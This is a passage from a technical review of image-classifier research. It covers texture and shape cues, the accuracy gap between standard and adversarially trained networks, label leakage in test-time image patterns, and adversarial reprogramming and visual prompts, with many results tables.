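Fine detail includes both the texture of a surface and the sharp edges that define a shape, and a frequency filter removes them together. To separate them, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, for their 2019 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. People mostly classified the images by shape, while standard convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture. The researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture, and this became a common explanation of the networks' weaknesses. Yin and colleagues, for instance, cite this bias as a realistic case of a network relying on local statistics that bad weather or digital processing can easily distort.

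Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the forced choice between shape and texture. When an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, the network's answer shows which cue prevails when the two conflict, as they never do in ordinary photographs, but not how much accuracy depends on either. A network could rely heavily on shape and still answer "elephant" if the artificial texture happened to be the stronger cue.

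They therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour separately, without adding a rival cue, and measured how much the performance of people and networks dropped. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour rather than the whole outline. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more strongly on texture.

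The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Texture and small pieces of contour both fit within a small patch of an image, so both results are compatible with networks that rely on local evidence and make limited use of overall form. No filter or distortion removes texture while leaving every small contour intact, so the results of suppression depend on how cleanly it separates the two.

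Neither answer would show that the networks use non-semantic features, because the debate is about which visible cues matter most. People can recognise both elephant skin and the curve of an ear, so a network that classifies by texture is using a recognisable part of the animal, even if people would give it less weight.

### Reducing a text to a few words

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea of a sufficient subset to language, using a procedure called input reduction. The procedure repeatedly removes the word that appears to matter least to the prediction, and stops when any further removal would change the prediction. What remains is often one or a few words that a reader would consider meaningless, although the model still gives its original answer.

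Carter and colleagues describe this technique as similar to theirs, but note that Feng's team did not investigate whether the leftover words reflect a statistical pattern in the dataset. Without that step, at least two explanations are possible. The fragment might contain a word that occurs more often with one label, as "said" did in the real articles of Verma's news corpus, or the model might respond unpredictably to a fragment unlike anything in its training data.

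A third possibility arises when a task has only two or three labels, because the model must return one of them even for an empty text. If that label matches the original prediction, the procedure can delete every informative word without changing the answer. Comparing each fragment's prediction with the one for an empty text would identify these cases.

Retraining on the fragments would test for a pattern in the dataset, but it would also reintroduce the leakage problem, because the remaining words depend on what the model predicted from the full text. Verma avoided this by removing the same 1,000 words from every article, so the choice of words could not reveal any particular article's label.

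## Comparing standard and adversarially trained models

Researchers can also study non-robust features without masking or filtering the images, by comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one, whose training discourages the use of those features. If the networks differed in nothing else, the difference in their test accuracy would be the amount that non-robust features add when robust ones are already available. This gain can be much smaller than the accuracy a network reaches with non-robust features alone, because the two kinds of feature often carry the same information about the class.

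### Five collections of medical images

Mouton and colleagues measured both quantities on five collections from MedMNIST, a family of benchmarks of small medical images. For each collection, they trained three networks with the same convolutional architecture on 32-by-32-pixel images. They used standard training for the first and adversarial training for the second. They trained the third solely on relabelled images, in which only adversarial signals were meant to predict the label.

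The adversarial training used a method called TRADES, which minimises

error on the ordinary image + β × change in the network's output under the worst allowed perturbation

with β set to 5 and a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. A larger β puts more weight on stable outputs and less on ordinary accuracy, so the gap depends partly on this setting.

On PathMNIST, the network trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24% balanced accuracy, 48 points above chance. But using non-robust features as well as robust ones raised accuracy by only about 12 points, from 76.08% for the robust network to 88.55% for the standard one. Across the five datasets, the robust networks scored 2 to 12 points lower than the standard ones. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the standard network reached 82.90% and the robust one 72.60%.

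The table gives the balanced accuracy of the robust networks on ordinary test images and under AutoAttack with the same limit of 4/255.

| Collection | Type of image | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scan | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slice | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

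The standard networks scored almost zero under attack. The adversarially trained ones lost 6 to 19 points, so they still used some non-robust features. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of network without an attack may therefore understate what these features contribute. The accuracy from non-robust features alone may overstate it, because Mouton and colleagues chose the target labels at random, which can let some robust features leak into the relabelled set, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

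Corrupted images reversed the ranking on four of the five datasets, including PathMNIST (24.89% for the standard network against 45.78% for the robust one) and OctMNIST (27.72% against 60.90%). None of the networks had been trained on such corruptions, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might reduce the difference.

PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Non-robust features alone gave 81.62% accuracy there, only two points below the robust network, and they continued to work well on corrupted X-rays, where the robust network had no advantage. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the useful signal is faint but spread across the whole X-ray. An adversary could reverse such a signal, while random noise would mostly cancel out.

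Mouton and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255. The robust networks became slightly less accurate on ordinary images, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Counting the images behind the gap

A difference in average accuracy doesn't show how many images each network classifies correctly that the other gets wrong. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts these images in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. Its robust networks come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). It mainly compares a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist total changes of up to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness.

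| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The standard network correctly classified 5,002 images that the adversarially trained network got wrong, and the reverse happened for 2,140 images. The standard network's net advantage is therefore 2,862 images, or 5.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the 5,002 images "spurious" because they think the standard network got them right through non-robust cues. They call the 2,140 images "jammed" and argue that the same kind of cue misled the standard network. A "natural jammer" is a non-robust cue that points to the wrong class in an unaltered photograph.

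Such signals must exist if useful features are imperfect. For example, a feature that is always +1 or −1 and has a usefulness of 0.3, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, points to the correct class on 65% of images and to the wrong one on 35%. It is still uncertain whether such signals explain most of the 2,140 errors.

### Filtering, cropping and grafting

Zhang and colleagues first removed fine detail with a low-pass filter. With a radius of 50, which keeps about 16% of the wave coefficients, the standard network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from zero. Its accuracy on the images that both networks had got right fell from 100% to 85.1%. With a radius of 30, which removes more detail, the standard network's accuracy on the spurious images fell from 100% to 23.7%. Because the radii differ, the results for the jammed and spurious images are not directly comparable.

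The filter with a radius of 50 made the standard network classify about 680 jammed images correctly, but it also made the network misclassify about 4,900 images that both networks had originally got right. Fine detail therefore helped the standard network far more often than it hurt it, although some of the new errors may have occurred because the network wasn't trained on filtered images.

The researchers then cropped the edges of each image and enlarged the rest to the original size. As they cropped more, the standard network improved on the jammed images and got worse on the spurious ones. Painting over a 2% border also corrected some errors, so resizing cannot be the only cause. The researchers suggest that many of the misleading cues lie near the border or in the background.

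Zhang and colleagues also cropped 2% from each of the 50,000 images, ran both networks on the cropped versions, and regrouped the images by the results. In a run that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 others joined it. They call this the "substitution paradox" because single jammers are easy to disrupt but their total number barely changes. An image can leave the group because the standard network becomes right or because the robust one becomes wrong, so not all 738 departures are corrections by the standard network.

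The last test combined the coarse waves of an image that both networks had classified correctly with the fine waves of a jammed image. If the fine waves were misleading by themselves, the hybrid should receive the jammed image's wrong label. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairings, compared with 0.1% for picking one of the 1,000 classes at random. Splitting a jammed image into coarse and fine waves and recombining them preserved its wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself was not destroying the effect.

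Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of the same picture, which they call "spectral-spatial locking". The grafting test rules out a pattern that produces the same wrong answer in any picture, but it would probably give a similar result for ordinary mistakes. For example, if a network mistakes one breed of dog for another because of its fur, adding the fur's fine detail to a picture of a teapot should not make the network output the wrong breed, because the teapot has none of the coarse features of a dog. Grafting fine detail from correctly classified images would show whether it ever makes a network give a new picture the original image's label.

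### How often two standard networks disagree

Networks that differ only in their random starting parameters also make different mistakes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their counts with those for two standard networks, but other studies report figures for such pairs.

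Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different starting parameters. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.50% of the images, so each was right where the other was wrong on about 4.25%. The share of jammed images was 4.28%.

That comparison involves two equally accurate networks, while the robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than the standard one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) provides pairs of standard networks that differ in accuracy. It studies software updates in which a better classifier replaces an old one but fails on some images that the old one classified correctly. The table orders the ImageNet pairs by their difference in accuracy, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

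| Pair of networks | Difference in accuracy | Only the weaker network right | Only the stronger network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18, trained twice | 0.05 points | 6.39% | 6.44% |
| Standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 4.39 points | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Robust and standard ResNet-50 | 5.72 points | 4.28% | 10.00% |
| Standard ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 | 7.38 points | 4.03% | 11.41% |

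The robust and standard pair falls between two pairs in which neither network had adversarial training. A somewhat weaker standard network is also right on about as many images that a stronger one gets wrong, so the number of jammed images is not evidence of a special kind of interference. Similarly, many of the 5,002 spurious images may be ones that a weaker network gets wrong, regardless of which features the stronger one used. Training recipes varied between studies, so small differences in the table mean little.

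Part of the improvement after filtering and cropping also comes from how the groups were chosen. The standard network starts with 0% accuracy on the jammed images and 100% on the spurious ones, so its accuracy can only rise on the first group and fall on the second. For example, a slight crop might make its answers on 100 borderline pictures as random as coin tosses. If it got 50 wrong before the crop, about 25 of those would become right and about 25 of the other 50 would become wrong, even if there were no jammers.

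This could also explain the substitution paradox. If a crop changes borderline answers but leaves both networks about as accurate as before, they should disagree on a similar number of images, though on different ones. Two other results fit this explanation. The standard network gave its answers an average probability of 52% on the jammed images, compared with 66% on the spurious ones, so many of its errors may have been borderline. The jammed groups found with different network designs also overlapped little, typically by less than 15% of the images in either group.

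None of this shows that jammers are rare. A fair test would take two standard ResNet-50s, select the images that only the second classifies correctly, and test the first on those images after applying the same filter and cropping them. If the first then classified about 32% of them correctly, the recovery Zhang and colleagues observed would need no special explanation. A much lower percentage would support their interpretation.

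### What else adversarial training changes

Even the net advantage of 5.7 points measures the effect of adversarial training, which is not quite the same as the contribution of non-robust features. Training with a higher perturbation limit discourages more features, because more of them count as non-robust. The gaps below, in percentage points, come from the counts that Zhang and colleagues give for three standard networks and their robust counterparts.

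| Network | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | 3.4 | 5.1 | 11.6 |

There is no single figure for how much non-robust features contribute to accuracy on ImageNet. The accuracy gap between standard and adversarially trained networks tends to shrink as the networks get larger, even though they all use the same images. One likely reason is capacity, meaning how complicated a rule the network can represent. A robust network must give the right answer for each image and all slightly altered versions of it, so a small network may be less able to use the available robust features. If so, part of the gap comes from robust features that the small network failed to learn.

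Too little training data can limit a robust network in a similar way. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on reconciling accuracy with robustness, cites earlier work titled "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data". If robust features are harder to learn from the same number of examples, adversarial training will lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to how useful the non-robust features it discourages are.

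The optimisation differs too. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their adversarial training took about ten times as much computing, so for some datasets they tried fewer training settings than for the standard networks. They also used accuracy on attacked images to decide when to stop adversarial training, which may not maximise accuracy on ordinary ones. These differences probably widened the gap, though the study doesn't show by how much.

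A better estimate would come from varying the network's size and the amount of data while holding the perturbation limit fixed. Any part of the accuracy gap that closes with a larger network or more images reflects the difficulty of robust training. A remaining gap would be stronger evidence that the features adversarial training discourages carry information the robust ones lack, as they do in some constructed datasets where accuracy and robustness provably conflict.

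### Whether the gap has narrowed

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the accuracy gap between standard and robust training for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The fairest comparisons use robust models whose exact design also has a published accuracy after standard training.

| Benchmark and attack limit | Models with an exact match | Average loss of accuracy |
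|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 10 | 14.0 points |

These averages cover models published over several years, and many of the standard scores come from original papers or older training recipes. If a robust model used a newer recipe, the comparison understates how much accuracy it lost through adversarial training. Some robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also trained on extra data, which can make the drop look smaller.

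The accuracy gap between standard and robust models on ordinary images has narrowed. The average robust ImageNet model from 2019 scored 62.6%, about 25 points below the best standard model available by then. The average for 2024 models was 77.4%, about 14 points below the best standard model. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 12 points to 8. These figures reflect both better training and better network designs. Extra data cannot explain most of the improvement on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none.

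Among CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 limit, the one that came closest to the best standard accuracy was still 4.3 points behind. It combines a robust classifier with a standard one, so part of its accuracy probably comes from features that adversarial training would have discouraged. Its small gap is therefore weak evidence that classifiers can do without such features.

RobustBench's most recent model dates from 2024, so Bunzel's comparison cannot show whether methods from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap further. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against changes such as random noise, masks and altered styles. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the rate of successful attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%, which suggests that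 more data alone improves resistance slowly. These attacks did not use the models' gradients, and the results concern resistance to attack rather than the accuracy cost of adversarial training.

### Transfer to new tasks

Salman and colleagues tested whether robust networks also do worse than standard ones on new tasks, as they should if non-robust features helped with every visual task. They used networks trained on ImageNet and 12 other image datasets, including photographs of aircraft, flowers and pets. In one version they kept each network's parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings. In another they continued training the whole network on the new task. For each dataset they compared the best robust network with the best standard one. The averages below are simple means over the 12 datasets.

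| New task | Fixed network, robust | Fixed network, standard | Retrained network, robust | Retrained network, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.6% | 68.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

When their parameters were kept fixed, the robust networks matched or beat the standard ones on every dataset, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Retraining the whole network reduced their average advantage from about five points to less than one. They were also better starting points for locating objects in pictures and tracing their outlines.

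The best perturbation limit varied widely, from 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100 to around a tenth of that for most of the other datasets, so the robust networks that transferred best were often only slightly robust. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that standard networks of different designs have more in common with slightly robust networks than with one another.

Salman and colleagues suspect that the best limit depends on how much fine detail a task requires. Enlarging the small CIFAR pictures to ImageNet's size spreads each original pixel over many new ones. When the researchers shrank the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best limits became similar to those for CIFAR. The largest advantages in the table may therefore come partly from blurry test pictures, which lack fine detail that a standard network relies on.

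Higher ImageNet accuracy still helped transfer when robustness was held constant. Among six network designs trained with a limit of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 after retraining. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately, and that a network's score on its original benchmark is not enough to judge how useful its features are elsewhere. They leave open why robust features transfer well. Adversarial training may remove signals peculiar to ImageNet, or help in some other way, such as by making the embeddings less sensitive to small differences between datasets.

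## Patterns added to images at test time

The signals examined so far were already in the images. Researchers can also add a pattern to each test image and measure how much accuracy rises without changing the network's parameters. The gains are often very large, but how to interpret them depends on whether the experimenter needed to know the image's correct label to choose the pattern.

### Reversing an adversarial attack

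The amicable aid of Kim and colleagues reverses an adversarial attack by searching for a change that lowers the network's loss on the correct label:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value

As in the formula for an attack, δ is the added change and y the true label. The search takes N steps, each of which computes

new x = x − (ε/N) · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

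The gradient ∇ₓ L contains one number for every pixel value, which is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss. The step therefore lowers every value with a positive gradient by ε/N and raises every value with a negative gradient by the same amount. An attack replaces the minus sign with a plus. Both methods clip any value that leaves the allowed range.

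Even a tiny step can have a large effect, because it moves all the values at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, one step moves each value by 0.0005. If the gradients had an average size of 0.01, the step would lower the loss by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0005, or 0.75. Since the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, a probability of 0.2 would rise to about 0.42.

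Kim and colleagues tested two limits, ε, on the size of the pattern added to ImageNet images. "Weak aid" uses ε = 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, which they describe as imperceptible. "Strong aid" uses ε = 10 and destroys the visible content.

| Network | Original images | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 100% | 77.59% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 100% | 87.62% |
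| MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100% | 91.53% |

Strong aid allows larger changes than weak aid but helps less because of how it searches for them. Its best possible result can't be worse, since the large limit allows every change that the small one does. But strong aid moves each value by 0.1 per step, 200 times as far as weak aid, and a gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large step. Kim and colleagues also attribute the lower scores to the step size.

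The researchers explain the effect geometrically. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixel values, and the region a network assigns to a class such as "Persian cat" extends far beyond photographs of Persian cats. An attack pushes an image out of the region for its true class. Amicable aid also moves the image away from natural photographs, but keeps it inside that region or brings it there. To check this, they estimated how far aided CIFAR-100 images were from natural ones and found that the distance grew with ε.

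### Why a perfect score does not mean better recognition

Amicable aid leaks the label, because every gradient step uses the true label y. If the label supplied for a picture of a cat were "toaster", the same steps would push the network towards "toaster", which is an ordinary targeted attack.

Essentially all of the 24-point gain comes from the supplied labels. If the experimenter did not know the true labels and used the network's own predictions instead, each step would raise the network's confidence in its original prediction, and ResNet50's accuracy would stay at about 76%.

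The added pattern has even more room for this information than a pixel mask does. Ten bits are enough to specify one of 1,000 classes, and the pattern has 150,528 adjustable numbers.

Leakage also affects the patterns that Kim and colleagues fitted to many images, since they measured accuracy on the same 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-100 images they used for fitting. They expected a shared helpful pattern to be harder to find than one that fools a network on many images, because it has to move every image into the region for its own class rather than just out of it. The helpful patterns worked better on networks trained with noise added in directions along which natural images vary little.

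Someone could use label leakage to cheat in an evaluation. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, describe a "false friend" who alters the images that a poor model gets wrong, so that the model passes the test. After deployment, the model fails on unaltered images. The researchers found that many types of substandard model were vulnerable to this on several datasets.

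### Marking objects whose class is known

Adding information about the answer is a sensible strategy when a designer controls the objects that a camera will see. The operator of a delivery drone can repaint the landing pad, and a factory can put stickers on its parts. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed stickers and surface textures that make objects easier for an existing network to recognise. Their loop for a "tiger" patch, for example, works as follows:

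1. Start with a patch of random pixels.
2. Take a training photograph of a tiger.
3. Rotate, resize and move the patch at random, then paste it over the photograph.
4. Compute the network's loss for the label "tiger".
5. Change each pixel value of the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat with other photographs and placements, leaving the network unchanged.

Placing patches at random favours those that work at many angles and sizes and on many pictures. Researchers made one patch for each class and pasted it at random positions on the validation images of that class. A patch covering about 5% of an ImageNet image raised accuracy by 26.3 percentage points.

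The researchers also applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the images after adding the patches. They had designed the patches without using these corruptions, but a patch of the same size still raised accuracy on the corrupted images by 31.7 points on average.

The experimenter has to look up the class of each of these benchmark photographs to know which patch to add. The gains therefore depend on label leakage and do not show that the network has become better at recognising tigers. Salman and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a designer with control over every pixel could write the correct label into the image.

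With a real object, the designer already knows the class when printing the sticker, so nobody has to supply it when the camera takes a picture. The sticker identifies the object as a number plate identifies a car, so it must be readable from an awkward angle or in fog. The benchmark gains are evidence about whether the network can read it in such conditions. The sticker must also be on the right object, since a "tiger" patch on a crate could make the network classify the crate as a tiger.

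QR codes are an obvious alternative for marking objects. Salman and colleagues made a QR code for each ImageNet class, placed the codes on the validation images, corrupted the images and ran standard decoding software. The codes gave much lower accuracy than the patches. The comparison somewhat favours the patches, because a classifier can still use the object's appearance when the patch is damaged, whereas a QR reader relies on the code alone.

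A small photograph can also serve as a mark and, unlike the other marks, is recognisable to people. To check that their optimised patches did more than add a typical picture of the class, the researchers took the training image with the lowest loss from each class and pasted it where the patch would go. This image worked better than a randomly chosen training image on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

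Another comparison used new classifiers trained on images that carried a fixed pattern of random noise for each class. These classifiers could learn the patterns during training, but they did worse under every type of corruption than an existing network with optimised patches. This suggests that a pattern works best when it matches features that the network already responds to strongly.

### Simulated flights and printed stickers

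Salman and colleagues designed textures for three-dimensional objects by placing computer models of a military jet, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry in front of varied backgrounds and adjusting the models' surfaces in the same way. They photographed the objects in a flight simulator from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations. The network recognised the objects more often with the new textures, both in clear conditions and in simulated snow and fog. When they painted the jet white to make it more visible, the network did worse than on the standard jet.

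In the landing test, a simulated drone used a network to estimate its horizontal position relative to a landing pad, then steered towards the pad. The pad had a texture designed to reduce the network's error. The test is free of label leakage because the texture is the same wherever the drone is, so it cannot encode the drone's position. With the texture, the drone landed correctly more often and in less time, which means that the texture made the position easier to work out from the image.

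For a physical test, the researchers printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without the patch.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

In total, the number of correct answers rose from 27 to 48 out of 72, so the patches still worked when printed and viewed through a phone camera under real lighting. But with one object per class and 18 poses for each, the size of the gain for any single class is uncertain.

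### Reprogramming a network with one fixed pattern

Other methods avoid label leakage by fitting one pattern on labelled training data and adding it to every test image. Any accuracy gain on new images must then come from how the pattern changes the network's processing of them.

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used this method to make ImageNet classifiers perform unrelated tasks. In one task, they placed a small picture containing one to ten white squares at the centre of a full-size image and filled the rest with a learned pattern, which they call an adversarial program. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then adjusted the pattern, but not the network, to make the network give the label assigned to the number of squares.

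A fixed pattern could not do this to a linear model. If x is the small picture and p the pattern, a linear model's output is

v · x + w · p

where v and w are fixed weights. The second term is the same for every picture, so changing p can make an answer more or less likely overall but cannot change how the model processes x. In a neural network, the pattern affects which parts of the network respond to the picture and how strongly.

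The table gives the range of test accuracies for six network designs. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

| Task | Networks trained on ImageNet | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% | – |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.0–97.5% | 10.3–93.3% |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels | 96.8–97.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6–69.1% | – |

In the shuffled version, Elsayed and colleagues rearranged the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance to photographs. The networks did about as well as on ordinary digits, so they did not need the strokes and curves that a person would look for. The researchers conclude that similarity between the old and new images does not explain reprogramming. Instead, the network's computations seem flexible enough for the pattern to redirect them to a new task. The modest CIFAR-10 scores fit this view, since they are close to what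 simpler networks without convolutional filters typically reach.

The effect does not seem to depend on non-robust features either. An adversarially trained network classified the digits with 97.5% accuracy, the same as the standard network. Adversarial training defends against small changes, but these patterns could be large. Nearly imperceptible patterns still worked, though less well.

Five of the six untrained networks scored at most 45.4%, but the sixth reached 93.3%, so training on photographs is not strictly necessary. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the other five may have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled starting parameters. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) treats how training affects reprogramming as a central question for the field.

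### Visual prompts for CLIP

Bahng and colleagues use the same idea in their visual prompts, which adapt a network to a useful task. Their 30-pixel border for CLIP contains 69,840 adjustable numbers. The average gain is 24 points, but it varies widely between datasets. The table compares CLIP alone, CLIP with the border, and a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings without an added pattern.

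| Dataset | CLIP alone | With border | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.1% | 88.4% | 65.4% |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 40.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Aerial images (RESISC45) | 42.4% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| Textures (DTD) | 43.0% | 57.1% | 74.6% |
| Flowers | 61.9% | 70.3% | 96.9% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 60.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% |
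| Food | 79.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| Pets | 85.9% | 85.0% | 89.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% |

The first four datasets account for about 84% of the total gain. On the other eight, the border added less than six points on average, and it slightly lowered accuracy on food and pets. Bahng and colleagues found that the border tended to help more on datasets whose images were less like ImageNet's and more like one another. They suggest that the border makes unfamiliar images more like those CLIP learned from, and that a single border cannot suit a very varied dataset.

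Some of the largest gains also reflect a poor starting point. On the house numbers, CLIP alone scored below the 10% expected from guessing. The border also partly compensates for unsuitable wording in the sentences that CLIP compares with each image, such as "This is a photo of a dog". Bahng and colleagues found that the border helped more on EuroSAT when they used sentences that worked badly on their own. Even a single added pixel raised accuracy on EuroSAT by about three points.

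The border looks like noise to people, but it may work simply by helping CLIP use visible features, such as the shape of a digit. Its success is therefore not evidence that the images themselves contain useful non-semantic features.

The border can also raise accuracy on images from sources not in the training set. On tissue images from new hospitals, CLIP scored 89.8% with a border, 84.9% with a linear classifier, and 83.3% after all its parameters were retrained. Bahng and colleagues argue that keeping the parameters fixed makes a model less likely to learn accidental correlations in the new training data. But on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, CLIP scored 51.7% with the border and 66.7% with the linear classifier.

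### Matching old labels to new ones

Visual prompts worked much worse on networks that return one of a fixed list of labels. With three such networks, Bahng and colleagues obtained average accuracies of 25.7% to 32.6%, about 40 points below linear classifiers trained on the same networks' embeddings. A major reason is the output-label mapping, which determines what each old label means in the new task. Bahng and colleagues chose this mapping arbitrarily, as Elsayed and colleagues had.

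In a small test on cats and dogs, Bahng and colleagues found that accuracy with a learned border was 100% when they used ImageNet labels for similar animals, such as "chihuahua" for dogs. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when they swapped the labels, so that a dog label meant "cat" and a cat label meant "dog". After the swap, the border had to make the network contradict what it had already learned, and the border mostly could not do this.

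In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared three ways to map old labels to new classes. The simplest assigns old labels at random. Frequency mapping runs the network on the new training images before fitting a pattern, and gives each new class the old label that the network predicts most often for its images. Iterative mapping repeats this matching throughout training, because the pattern changes the network's predictions. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

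| Dataset | Random mapping | Frequency mapping | Iterative mapping | Linear classifier, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 9.3% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| Flowers | 11.0% | 20.0% | 27.9% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.9% | 18.1% | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| House numbers | 73.5% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 65.0% |

Changing only the mapping raised accuracy on pets by more than 50 points. Many of the pet breeds are also ImageNet classes, so a good mapping lets the network use the classes it already recognises. On house numbers, the mapping made little difference to accuracy, presumably because no ImageNet label corresponds to a digit.

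Iterative mapping also produced matches that people can understand. It paired marigolds with the ImageNet label "orange", apparently because the flower and the fruit have a similar colour and shape. The learned pattern still looked like noise, but the features the network responded to were at least partly recognisable.

Chen and colleagues found that the patterns could beat full retraining on ABIDE, a very small medical dataset, but not with every network. With a ResNet-18, the patterns with iterative mapping scored 76.9%, compared with 60.6% for full retraining. With a ResNet-50, they scored 63.5%, compared with 70.2% for full retraining.

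### How much the learned pattern adds

A pattern may appear to improve a network only because the mapping from the network's labels to the new classes leaves out most of the network's scores. An ImageNet classifier returns a score for each of 1,000 labels, and a one-to-one mapping to ten new classes discards 990 of them. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a frozen network performs when the mapping uses all the scores, without training the pattern.

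Their method, YORO, leaves the pattern at its starting value and runs the network once on each training image. It then computes the average scores μ_c for each new class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary within classes. For a test image with scores z, it chooses the class with the highest value of

zᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. In plain words, it looks for the class whose average scores are closest to those of the test image, and gives less weight to differences that are common within classes. The formula is a standard statistical method called linear discriminant analysis. In practice, Li and colleagues blend Σ with a simpler matrix to make the estimate more stable.

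The fairest comparison uses a learned overlay that covers the whole image, because in that comparison every method resized the images the same way. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Method | Passes spent training the overlay | Average of 12 datasets | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative mapping | 200 | 43.2% | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| Best earlier mapping fitted without gradients | 200 | 50.7% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
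| Linear mapping learned with the overlay | 200 | 60.8% | 83.7% | 89.5% |
| YORO | 0 | 69.1% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| YORO with overlay training | 20 | 71.9% | 84.7% | 84.5% |

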